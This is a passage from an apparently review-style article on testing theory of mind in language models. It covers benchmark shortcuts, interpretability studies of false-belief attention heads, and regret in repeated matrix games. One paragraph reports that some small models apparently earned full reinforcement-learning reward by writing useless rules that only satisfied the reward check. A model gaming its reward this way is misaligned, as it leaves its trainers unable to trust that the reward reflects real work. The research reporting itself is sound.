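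Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions were the exception, and Sarangi and Salam argue that the model did so well on them because of a pattern in the data. They also trained models on one order at a time. The last row of the table is a calculation for a rule described below the table.

| Trained on | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First-order questions only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
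| Fourth-order questions only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| A rule that ignores the names in the question | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

Training the model on fourth-order questions lowered its accuracy on first-order ones from 65.8% to 35.0%. A person who could answer a fourth-order question, such as what Isabella thinks Aiden thinks Charlotte thinks Emma thinks, would have no trouble with a first-order one, such as what Emma thinks.

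Sarangi and Salam don't identify the pattern, but a simple one would produce scores much like these. The answer in Hi-ToM usually depends on which of the people named in the question left first. A fourth-order question names four of the five characters, so the first person to leave is one of them about 80% of the time. A model could therefore do well by always answering with the place where the object was when the first person left. On first-order questions, which name only one character, this would be right only about 20% of the time. The real figures would be somewhat higher because the object may stay put while several people leave, though messages and later chapters complicate the calculation. Nobody has checked whether the model used this rule, but its scores rise with each order much as the rule's would.

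### How far the studies conflict

The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that training on lower orders raised fourth-order accuracy to about 94%, and both doubt that high scores on these benchmarks require the reasoning the benchmarks are meant to test. The reversed pattern of difficulty also appears in Lu and colleagues' results. Nine of their ten trained models scored higher on the new fourth-order questions than on the original Hi-ToM, even though most of Hi-ToM is easier, while every untrained model scored lower on the new questions.

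The two groups disagree about what counts as generalising. Lu and colleagues describe the 7B model's reasoning as transferable, citing its results on fourth-order questions, rewritten ExploreToM stories and ToMi. The first two came from the same generators as the training data. The 26-point improvement on ToMi, which came from a different generator, is evidence of transfer, but Hi-ToM extends ToMi's format, so many rules that work for one will also work for the other. Sarangi and Salam chose tests that look less like the training data and found almost no transfer.

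A high score on new Hi-ToM stories could equally come from a shortcut or from belief tracking. Transfer to a differently built test is a stronger check because a shortcut depends on how the items were made. Knowing where an object was when the first person left doesn't help with a conversation about Linda's dog, but an ability to track who knows what would help with both. If training on Hi-ToM had raised scores on FANToM's lists, a shortcut could explain the improvement only if both tests shared it.

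A failure to transfer is weaker evidence. OpenToM's stories are longer, and some of its questions require extra inferences about containers, so a model might get better at tracking beliefs and still answer incorrectly. Averages can also hide a gain. Accuracy on OpenToM's first-order location questions rose from 79% to 90% after training on FANToM alone, although there were only about 100 such questions and no other training set had as large an effect. The flat scores show that training on 900 questions per set did not give this model a broadly useful skill, but they don't show that small models can't learn one.

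### Training on tests with fewer shortcuts

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, blame the training data. They had a language model propose simple rules for answering the questions in eight benchmarks, then ran each rule as code on other questions from the same benchmark. They flagged a benchmark if a rule beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 points. They also looked for words that hinted at the answer. ToMi, Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM all failed, so both earlier studies had trained only on flagged benchmarks.

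Two rules together answer 87% of ExploreToM's questions correctly without considering anyone's beliefs, even though ExploreToM searched for hard stories. The first rule picks the only or most prominent room when the question asks for a room, and the second picks the last container mentioned when it asks for a container. The search may have helped to create this shortcut. If models tend to see false beliefs where there are none, the stories they fail, which the search favors, will often be ones in which the object's latest location is the right answer.

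Some of the other rules are less damaging than they sound. The ToMi rules name the final container when a question says "really" and the first when it says "beginning", which is the correct way to answer the reality and memory questions. For Hi-ToM, Zhong and colleagues report that a rule based on where the object was when the "outermost agent" left is right 95% of the time. Taken literally, this rule fails on the tomato question, because the tomato was in a bucket when Gracie left. They may have meant the first person to leave.

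Zhong and colleagues then trained a 7B Qwen model on OpenToM, one of the four sets that passed the audit, and tested it on two others:

| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% |

Here reinforcement learning beat supervised training and produced some transfer. The nine-point increase on ExploreToM is hard to interpret because simple rules score so well on it. The increase on ToMATO, which passed the audit, is better evidence, but it is only about three points.

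In a second check, similar to Ullman's alterations, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 change a few words in each story to reverse the right answer, for example by turning "like" into "dislike". With supervised training, accuracy on OpenToM fell from 83% on the original stories to 66% on the altered ones. With reinforcement learning, it fell from 89% to 81%. The larger drop suggests that OpenToM still contains cues that the audit missed.

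Training on ExploreToM also had mixed effects on Hi-ToM scores. In the original experiment, by Sclar and colleagues, it raised Llama's score from 30% to 59%. Zhong and colleagues found that it lowered their 7B model's score from 43.6% to about 35%, and Sarangi and Salam also found a drop. Sclar and colleagues used almost 80,000 questions, balanced across types of story, while Sarangi and Salam used 900. A single rule may be less likely to succeed on a larger and more varied set, but the models also differed, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

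A newer approach rewards a model for writing a rule that links what a character believes to what the character will do. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "If Noor believes the pitcher contains the oat milk, then she will use it". The approach was meant to close the gap between awareness and behaviour that SimpleToM exposed. It averaged 74.2% accuracy across four benchmarks and five sizes of Qwen model, compared with 67.0% for reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning.

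However, the program that gives the reward checks only that the rule contains an "if" clause and that the final answer is right, so a model can get the full reward with a useless rule. Some of the smaller models seem to have done this. They became more accurate on most of the tests, but GPT-4o-mini became less accurate when Oh and colleagues gave it these models' rules. Rules from the larger models usually helped it. The test questions also came from the same four benchmarks as the training questions, and Oh and colleagues warn against treating the gains as evidence that a model reliably understands mental states in real situations.

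## What models compute when they pass a false-belief test

The smallest model that Lu and colleagues trained gave the right answer about the tomato without writing any reasoning first, so its output doesn't show whether it worked out what Ella knew or applied a rule about who left first. To find out which a model is doing, researchers examine and alter the numbers inside it while it processes a story. Outsiders can do this only with openly available models.

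### Answers from 41 models

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, February 2026) shows how much researchers can learn from models' answers alone. The study tested 41 open models from five families on 192 short passages. In one passage, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. In the true-belief version, David is there when she moves it. The passage stops just before the location, and the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge".

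Each of the 12 scenarios had 16 versions. These varied whether David saw the move, which place the passage mentioned first, which it mentioned last, and whether the final sentence described what David thinks or only where he looks. A model that always named the place mentioned first, the place mentioned last or the starting place would therefore score 50%.

In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities reliably depended on whether the character had seen the move. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, and the best, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 74.5%. The 613 human participants, who read one passage each, scored 82.7%. Models ten times larger scored about eight percentage points higher on average, although the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 beat the 32-billion-parameter version.

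Trott and colleagues asked whether people could learn to reason about beliefs from language alone. These models learn mostly from text, so their behaviour gives some idea of what can be learned from it. The researchers conclude that learning from text can produce some sensitivity to what others know, but perhaps not as much as people have. For every model, whether David saw the move helped to predict people's answers even after the researchers accounted for the model's probabilities. People may also draw on social experience or innate abilities.

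People shared one bias with the models. They chose the starting place more often when the sentence used "thinks" than when it used "looks for", and the size of this effect was near the middle of the models' range. "John thinks the book is in the box" often implies some doubt that the book is there, and a reader could learn that implication from text.

The conclusion about the limits of text applies only to the models tested, which did not include the strongest commercial ones. But size alone probably would not have closed the gap, since seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, scored between 57.8% and 73.4% on the same passages.

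The best model's score also overstates how well it followed the characters, because part of its success seems to have come from reacting to the word "thinks". In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) asked OLMo 2 13B about the character who had moved the object. When the sentence began "Marta thinks", the model favoured the object's starting place, even though Marta had moved it and the model could correctly name her as the person who did. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake about Mark and the cat. Before its final stages of training, OLMo 2 13B was above chance on false-belief passages only when they said "thinks", and below chance when they said "looks for".

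Rivière and colleagues also tested saved copies of models from different points in training. Pythia models, trained on less than about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2, stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model did not improve either, despite being trained on so much text. The two larger ones improved only late in training, so the ability seems to require both a larger model and a great deal of training text.

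### Swapping one part of a computation

A language model splits text into tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. Every layer contains attention heads, small components that select earlier tokens and copy information from them to the current one. Heads often specialise. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes some that link verbs to their objects and others that continue a pattern that has already appeared once in the text.

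An attention head can attend strongly to a word without affecting the answer, so ToMBench's attention maps were weak evidence. Causal mediation measures a head's effect directly. Researchers run a model on two matched prompts, a source and a target. They replace one head's output in the target run with its output from the source run, then let the target run continue. If the answer shifts, the head's output carries information that affects the answer.

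Sahin and colleagues did this in November 2026 for all 1,920 heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one at a time, at the last token before the answer. In one of their three stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Alice will look for it on Elm Avenue if she missed the move, and on Juniper Lane if she saw it.

If a swap between those two versions changed the answer, the head could be carrying either of two things. One is the street name itself. The other is a signal that Alice's belief no longer matches the world, which the researchers call divergence. They separated the two by also exchanging the streets:

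| What differs | Source story | Target story | Answer if the head carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence only | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses the move (answer: Elm) | Juniper to Elm, Alice sees it (answer: Elm) | Juniper |
| Answer only | Juniper to Elm, Alice misses it (answer: Juniper) | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (answer: Elm) | Juniper |
| Both | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (answer: Elm) | Elm to Juniper, Alice sees it (answer: Juniper) | Elm |

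In the first row, a head that carried only the words "Elm Avenue" would not change the model's answer, because the correct answer to both stories is Elm Avenue. A head that carried "use the old location" would push the model towards Juniper Lane, where the truck started in the target story. Juniper Lane is the wrong answer to both stories, so the model could not have got it by copying the source story's answer.

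The researchers scored each swap using logits, the numbers a model assigns to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. Let *A* be the logit of the answer in the last column and *B* the logit of the target story's correct answer, and let *A′* and *B′* be their values after the swap. The score is (*A′* − *B′*) − (*A* − *B*). If the correct answer's logit was six higher than the other answer's before the swap and two higher afterwards, the head would score four.

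The heads that mattered in the first row were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48, and those that mattered in the second row were in layers 36 to 46. Only five heads were in both groups. The model therefore seems to determine whether to use the old or the current location before it retrieves the name of the place.

The third row tests this account. If the two steps are separate, a head's score when both things change should roughly equal the sum of its scores when each changes alone. Across all heads, the correlation between that sum and the measured score was 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the divergence scores alone and 0.72 for the answer scores alone. In Google's Gemma-2-27B-it, the correlation for the sum was 0.99, and the two groups of heads were in the same order.

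### The false-photograph control

None of this shows that the first group of heads has anything to do with minds. Developmental psychologists faced a similar problem. A child who fails the Sally-Anne test might have trouble with beliefs in particular, or with anything that represents the world as it used to be. In 1990 Deborah Zaitchik introduced a control for this, the false-photograph task. In a version given in *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, Julia photographs an ice cream van in front of a pond, and the van then moves to the market place. The question is where the van is in the picture. The correct answer, in front of the pond, doesn't depend on anyone holding a false belief.

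Young children find the photograph task about as hard as a false-belief task. But *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* notes that autistic children, and deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign, reliably pass the photograph task but struggle with false-belief tasks. Many psychologists took such results as evidence that people have a system specifically for reasoning about minds.

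Leekam (2016), in *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, reviews an objection to this. Julia's photograph is out of date but not false, because it correctly shows where the van was. A signpost that still points to the playground after the van has moved to the church misrepresents the present, as a false belief does. Typically developing children's scores on signpost tasks correlate strongly with their scores on false-belief tasks, even after allowing for age and performance on photograph tasks. In one study, autistic children did as badly on a similar task about a signal as on false-belief tasks. Leekam concludes that they have a general difficulty with representations.

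Brain imaging studies have used the same control. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, a meta-analysis, found 15 studies that compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. The right temporoparietal junction, a brain area, usually responds more to the belief stories. But Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011), in *False belief vs. false photographs*, found that the photograph stories place heavy demands on working memory, which is known to reduce activity in that area. So the difference may not arise because the area is specialised for thinking about minds.

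### Photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues gave Qwen photograph versions of their stories, in which someone photographs the food truck either before or after Bob moves it. They also wrote a version in Python, with no people, places or ordinary sentences. The program creates a list called *a* and defines *b* from it. It then changes one entry in *a*, for example from R to S, and the model must give the entry at the same position in *b*. The correct answer is R if *b* is a copy of *a*, and S if *b* is just another name for the same list.

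Mostly the same heads mattered in all three tasks. The heads' divergence scores for beliefs correlated more strongly with their scores for code (0.87) than with those for photographs (0.76). The correlation between photographs and code was 0.85.

The same head could still carry different signals in different tasks. To test this, the researchers measured how the average output of 22 of the divergence heads differed between outdated and up-to-date cases in each task. They then added the difference from one task to the heads' output in another and measured how far this pushed the model towards the other answer. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of adding the task's own difference.

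| Prompts tested | Difference taken from beliefs | From photographs | From code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Assigning the same differences to the wrong heads had almost no effect. A signal taken from photographs shifted the answers about Alice slightly more than one taken from stories about beliefs, which is hard to explain if these heads process only information about minds. The other rows show less sharing. On the photograph task, a signal from code had less than a quarter of the effect of a signal from photographs. This may be partly because the researchers chose the 22 heads for their role in belief stories. They also tested each task's own signal on the same prompts they had used to calculate it, which may have exaggerated the 100% figures.

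When Alice's belief is false, the retrieval heads normally attend more to the old location than to the current one. To test how the earlier heads influence the later ones, the researchers calculated the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories in the model's internal state after layer 41. When they subtracted a multiple of this difference from the internal state in false-belief stories, the retrieval heads attended more to the current location. Adding it in true-belief stories had the opposite effect.

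This intervention changed attention more than it changed answers. Qwen switched to the other location in only 5% of the false-belief stories and 31% of the true-belief ones, perhaps partly because retrieval heads in layers 36 to 41 had already run by then. Undoing only the change to the later heads' queries reversed 21% of the push towards the other answer in false-belief stories and 58% in true-belief stories. The signal evidently affects the answer partly by directing retrieval and partly by other routes.

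### Outdated, first-mentioned or false

The old location always comes first in the stories, so the stories alone can't show whether a model is using the outdated location or just the first one mentioned. In the Python programs, Sahin and colleagues could vary position separately. The outputs of the divergence heads were much more alike for two programs that both used a copy than for two whose answers came from similar positions. When the correct answer was in the same position in both programs, swapping the heads' outputs still had 89% to 99% of its usual effect. So these heads do more than pick the first candidate, at least in code.

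In another set of programs, the entry in question was sometimes the same in the copied list and the original. The heads' outputs depended on whether the list was a copy but, surprisingly, not measurably on whether that entry differed between the two. This suggests that the heads indicate which version of the world the answer should come from, not whether that answer is out of date.

Leekam's objection to the photograph task also applies here. The copied list, the old photograph and Alice's belief were all accurate at first and then became outdated. None involves a belief that was wrong from the start, like Sam's belief that a bag of popcorn contains chocolate. The experiments therefore show a general mechanism for choosing between old and current information. Whether the same heads handle the Smarties test is unknown, though a patching experiment on mislabelled containers would be easy to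 run.

### Circuitry for minds, memorised stories or general machinery

Sahin and colleagues compare three explanations of how models pass. The first is that they have circuitry specialised for beliefs, as many neuroscientists think people do. The second is that they have memorised how false-belief stories usually go. The researchers favour the third, that models use general machinery for tracking changing information.

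The Python results are the strongest evidence against the explanation that the model relies on memorised stories, because the code has no characters who leave a room. A memorised pattern that covered Alice, a photograph and a copied variable would be so abstract that it would be close to a general method. However, all the prompts had a simple, regular structure, and the researchers have not tested these heads on stories as varied as ExploreToM's, so the method may still be narrow.

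The evidence against specialised circuitry is weaker. The swaps were made only at the last token, when the model was about to answer. Before that, it must have worked out from the story that Alice was out of sight when Bob moved the truck. For a photograph, it must instead work out whether someone took it before or after the move. If a model has any machinery specific to minds, it likely uses it in this earlier step, and patching only the last token could miss it.

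Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories in which one character fills a container with beer and another fills a second one with coffee. The model seems to label characters, containers and drinks by their order of appearance, and to store the labels for each character and container together with its representation of the drink. It then uses these labels to find the right drink when asked about a character.

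Swapping internal states between two stories shows the difference between a drink's label and the drink itself. In one pair, the correct answer was coffee, the second drink, for the original story and tea, the first drink, for the other. Pasting the other story's last-token state into the middle layers of Llama-3-70B as it processed the original story changed its answer to beer, the original story's first drink, because the state contained the label "first drink". In later layers, the same swap produced "tea", because by then the state contained the drink itself.

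Prakash and colleagues found that when the story said one character could observe the other, a further signal let the model include the other's actions in the observer's belief. This is closer to working out what someone knows. But their prompts stated outright who could observe whom, so the model didn't have to infer it from a closed door or a transparent bag.

Two other papers support the general reading. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that models store both colours in the same format and use a separate signal, at the question, to select the believed or the real colour. When they replaced that signal, the model switched to the other colour in its own prompt every time. In the companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental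 spaces* (2026), they found that a component controlling answers about hypothetical situations also had a large effect on answers about beliefs, fiction and the past.

The companion paper's main experiments used models with about three billion parameters. In the first paper, Steele and colleagues found that three models of that size could not reliably infer a belief from what a character had seen, while three with seven billion could. So the companion paper shows that models distinguish a stated belief from reality much as they distinguish what a painting depicts from reality, but it provides little evidence about how larger models infer an unstated belief.

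A model that uses general machinery could still have theory of mind, even if that requires its computation to match people's. If Leekam is right, people also rely partly on general abilities to understand beliefs. But a signal meaning only "use the old version" is not enough once two characters believe different things, because the model must also link each version to the right person. OLMo 2 13B was more likely to give Marta the wrong belief when David had a false one. A signal that isn't linked to a particular person would produce this sort of error, but nobody has checked whether that was the cause. Sahin and colleagues suggest testing stories with several characters or more than two locations, which would also show whether the signal points to a particular stored belief or only favours one of two answers.

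### Larger and newer models

Sahin and colleagues studied two models, Qwen (14 billion parameters) and Gemma (27 billion), but ran some of the most important tests only on Qwen. In Gemma, they again found two groups of heads, with the earlier group overlapping for beliefs and photographs. Gemma's earlier heads also distinguished copied lists from renamed ones. But the researchers did not transfer signals between tasks in Gemma, so only the Qwen results show that a photograph's signal can change an answer about a belief.

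Larger models may use similar machinery. Prakash and colleagues studied the same Qwen model alongside Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, and describe one lookback mechanism for all three. Keeping track of which version of something a question refers to is useful for nearly all text and code, so a larger model would probably keep this ability. Finding a general mechanism in a larger model would not rule out additional circuitry for beliefs.

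Sahin and colleagues could concentrate on a single token because they asked for a short answer with no explanation. The newest reasoning models may instead write hundreds of words about what Alice saw before they answer, and their last step may be to copy a location from that text. Researchers would then have to trace how the model produced the text. For the strongest commercial models, only the companies that own them can do this.

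## Repeated matrix games: predicting a partner and adapting to one

Nothing the model does changes where Alice looks for the food truck. In a game, the model also has to choose its own moves, and a correct prediction about the other player helps only if the model acts on it. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken" because they test only the prediction.

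Psychologists can usually test prediction alone, because they assume that a person who knows what someone will do will use that knowledge. Riemer and colleagues think this assumption is unsafe for language models, which often give inconsistent answers about the same situation. The gap between models' scores on SimpleToM's awareness and behaviour questions supports this view. People sometimes fail to use what they know too, as adults' mistakes in the director task show. But hardly anyone would keep playing at random against an opponent who always plays Rock, as some language models did.

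### Prediction error and regret

In a repeated matrix game, two players choose their moves at the same time, a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of moves, and they play many rounds. Riemer and colleagues use such games to measure two abilities separately. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do, or the beliefs, goals or feelings behind it. They measure it by how far the predictions are from the truth, which in these games is the percentage of the partner's moves that the model gets wrong. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to a particular partner by responding rationally to its behaviour. They measure it by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible play against the same partner:

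Δ(*s*, *π*, *ρ*, *T*) = Σ (*b*ₜ − *r*ₜ), summed over rounds *t* = 1 to *T*

Here Δ is the total regret and *s* is the game's starting state. The model's policy, *π*, is its rule for choosing a move given what has happened so far, and *ρ* is the partner's policy. *T* is the number of rounds, *b*ₜ is the reward in round *t* from the best possible play against that partner, and *r*ₜ is the reward the model gets. Dividing Δ by *T* gives the regret per round.

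In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner who always plays Rock, always playing Paper earns 1 point per round, for a regret of 0. A player who picks at random wins, ties and loses equally often, averaging 0 points, so the regret is 1 per round, or 100 points over 100 rounds. Always playing Scissors loses every round, for a regret of 2 per round.

Riemer and colleagues also calculated the regret of an imaginary player who makes the best reply to each of the model's predictions. If the partner plays Rock and the model predicts Paper, this player chooses Scissors and scores 2 points less than with Paper. If the model predicts Scissors, the player chooses Rock and scores 1 point less than with Paper. A wrong prediction therefore lowers the score by about 1.5 points on average, so a model that predicts 92.1% of moves correctly would have a regret of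 about 0.12 per round (0.079 × 1.5) if it acted on its predictions.

### A hundred rounds against one move

In the first experiment, each model played 100 rounds against a partner who always made the same move. The prompt gave the payoffs and the result of every earlier round.

| | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
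| Tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | 94.3% | 0.085 | 0.904 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.056 | 0.973 |

The tabular learner is a simple program that keeps a table of how well each move has scored. All the language models predicted the partner's moves well, but the LLaMA-2 models and Falcon hardly did better than random play. Riemer and colleagues report that common open models chose the three moves about equally often. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. It is sensible against an unknown expert, but it doesn't take advantage of someone who has played Rock 50 times in a row.

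The high prediction scores are weak evidence of theory of mind, though. The partner never changes its move, so always predicting its previous move would be right in at least 99 rounds out of 100.

### How much of the gap comes from the prompt

The two tasks also had different formats. To get a prediction, the researchers had the model complete a sentence such as "In round 5, you chose Option J and the other player chose Option". The prompt already contained a sentence like this for every earlier round, so the model only had to continue the pattern, which language models do very well. To get a move, they asked the model which option it would choose.

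In later experiments they asked for predictions with a question too. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, this made most of the models' predictions much worse:

| Both asked as questions | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 50.5% | 0.743 | 1.123 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 59.6% | 0.606 | 0.881 |
| LLaMA-3 70B Instruct | 72.4% | 0.414 | 0.444 |
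| Mistral Large 2 | 91.1% | 0.133 | 0.181 |

When the formats match, the gap nearly disappears for the two newer models, so much of the original contrast seems to come from comparing text completion with question answering.

The format doesn't explain everything. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players score only if they choose the same option, and one option gives the model 10 points and the other 7. The best reply to a partner who always chooses the same option is to choose it too. Mistral Large 2 predicted 93.5% of its partner's moves when asked. Acting on those predictions would have given it a regret of 0.575 per round, but its actual regret was 1.955.

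Poor exploration can't explain the gap against these partners, because the model is given the payoffs and shown the partner's move after every round. An ideal player would guess only in the first round and lose about 1 point in 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors. The tabular learner, which isn't given the payoffs, has to explore and still lost only about 8 points.

### From a prediction to a move

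Riemer and colleagues tried many other prompts on LLaMA-3 and Mistral Large 2. They also added the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows the regret per round against partners who never change their move.

| | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
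|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular learner | 0.083 | 0.211 | 0.086 |
| LLaMA-3, plain question | 0.444 | 1.391 | 0.996 |
| LLaMA-3, step by step | 0.213 | 2.475 | 0.892 |
| LLaMA-3, step by step with three examples | 0.121 | 0.526 | 2.773 |
| LLaMA-3, given its own prediction first | 0.256 | 1.613 | 0.550 |
| LLaMA-3, told the partner's actual move | 0.238 | 1.343 | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large 2, plain question | 0.181 | 1.955 | 0.688 |
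| Mistral Large 2, summary, then step by step | 0.127 | 0.498 | 0.385 |

No prompt worked well in all three games. The idea of giving a model its own prediction came from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 could name turn-taking as the solution to the Battle of the Sexes, but it took turns only when it first had to predict the other player's move. The same approach did not close the gap for LLaMA-3.

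In the most revealing row, the prompt stated the partner's next move. LLaMA-3 only had to find the best reply in a short list of payoffs, but it still did worse than the tabular learner in every game. Two other versions of the prompt also told the model to maximise its points. Without the record of earlier rounds, its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors rose to 1.275, which is worse than random play. With the record but without the payoffs, it fell to 0.103. LLaMA-3 seems to have relied on which moves had won before rather than working out a reply. This weakness in using a table of payoffs would presumably hurt the model just as much against a machine that always showed the same symbol, but Riemer and colleagues did not include such a control.

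In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for the same gap between prediction and adaptation inside three open models. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played games with two moves against opponents who chose between them with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained a linear formula to estimate those probabilities from a model's internal state just before it chose a move. The best reply to this estimate would have earned more than the model's own choices in about 95% of games. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal play.

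Sobotka and colleagues call the decoded estimate an internal belief, but here it may be little more than a tally, because the same kind of formula did nearly as well when given the raw record of the game instead of the model's internal state. The estimate still had some influence on the model's choices. Pushing the internal state towards a different opponent strategy moved the choices in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the estimate into the prompt changed the choices more, but didn't reliably raise the payoff. The models also tended to favour one action letter over the other, a bias unrelated to the opponent that explains some of the lost points.

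Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, list three possible reasons why models fail to act on some of the information they have. They may lack the ability, they may have it but not use it unprompted, or they may represent the other player's mind without using this to choose an action. The results for LLaMA-3 suggest a less interesting explanation for these games: the model may simply have trouble working out which move has the highest payoff.

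### Low regret without a mind

The tabular learner makes it hard to treat low regret as evidence of mental-state reasoning. For each combination of moves in the previous round, it stores an estimate of how much each of its own moves will earn. Its estimates start out optimistic so that it tries every move, and it then settles on the ones that earn well. It does not represent other players' desires or beliefs, but it beat LLaMA-3 and Mistral Large 2 in every game in the table.

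Riemer and colleagues accept this. They use "theory of mind" to describe a capability, and say that the problem it solves should be kept separate from the method for solving it. In reinforcement learning, programs with and without an explicit model of their surroundings can produce the same behaviour, so they see no reason to require such a model. Kosinski takes a similar position.

This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to let a model negotiate for them, but it makes functional theory of mind hard to distinguish from learning by trial and error. A high regret score also doesn't show whether the model misjudged its partner, misread the payoffs or favored the option labeled J. The method matters when the game changes, because a person who works out that an opponent is copying them can use that insight under different payoffs, whereas the tabular learner would have to start again.

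The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a flawed test with unchanging partners, because defecting is the best reply to both. A program could have no regret by always defecting, without using its partner's moves at all. A model that cooperates out of habit would do badly even if it predicted its partner's moves perfectly.

### What reasoning models changed

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better against unchanging partners. Riemer and colleagues also tested it against partners that respond to its moves. In the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma, these partners play tit-for-tat, repeating the model's last move. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, they play whatever would have beaten the model's last move.

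| Game and partner | DeepSeek, moves predicted correctly | DeepSeek, regret per round | Tabular learner, regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper, Scissors, unchanging | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.083 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors, reacting | 38.6% | 0.906 | 0.224 |
| Battle of the Sexes, unchanging | 97.2% | 0.126 | 0.211 |
| Battle of the Sexes, reacting | 94.5% | 0.045 | 0.468 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, unchanging | 83.1% | 0.121 | 0.086 |
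| Prisoner's Dilemma, reacting | 88.9% | 4.789 | 0.248 |

The reported regret of 4.789 can't be right with the payoffs printed in the paper. Steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner earns 8 points per round, and even the worst possible play earns about 5, so regret can't be much more than 3. DeepSeek probably did play badly, but how badly is unknown.

In the first row, the usual gap is reversed. DeepSeek played almost perfectly but predicted only 63.7% of the moves of a partner who never changed. Riemer and colleagues call this functional theory of mind without literal theory of mind, and wonder whether training models to reason damages their ability to predict. The wording of the prompt may be a simpler explanation. In their step-by-step prompt for predictions, the question of which option the other player chose is followed by the instruction "Choose the best action by thinking step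 by step". If DeepSeek received this prompt, it may sometimes have given its own best move instead of a prediction. Against Rock, that would be Paper, which would count as a wrong prediction. In the Battle of the Sexes, the best move is always the same as the partner's, so this confusion would not cause errors, and DeepSeek's predictions there were 97.2% correct.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) helps explain the trouble with tit-for-tat. The researchers had a smaller, 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each of five opponents. The "grim" opponent cooperates until the model defects, then defects in every later round. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning after each sentence to ask which opponent it was facing and what it would do. The table compares its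 answers before any reasoning with its answers at the end.

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before → after | Probability of the best move, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 0.27 → 0.83 |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 0.34 → 0.94 |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 0.32 → 0.87 |
| Grim | 10% → 21% | 0.41 → 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 0.71 → 0.35 |

Reasoning seems to help against four opponents and hurt against the fifth. But the best move against the first three is to defect, as it is against the grim opponent once the model has provoked it. Only tit-for-tat always rewards cooperation. A model that decided, after reasoning, to defect against everyone would therefore produce much the same pattern, and would appear to adapt well to four of the five opponents. This model didn't quite do that, since it cooperated more often in the tit-for-tat rounds where it had recognised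 its opponent.

In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had given the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then switched to a wrong one. Its own moves had made a tit-for-tat player hard to distinguish from one who always defects, because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds and the two look identical after ten rounds of mutual defection. The model could have told them apart by cooperating once and observing the response. Too little exploration is therefore probably a large part of the problem with partners who react, though it can't explain failures against partners who never change.

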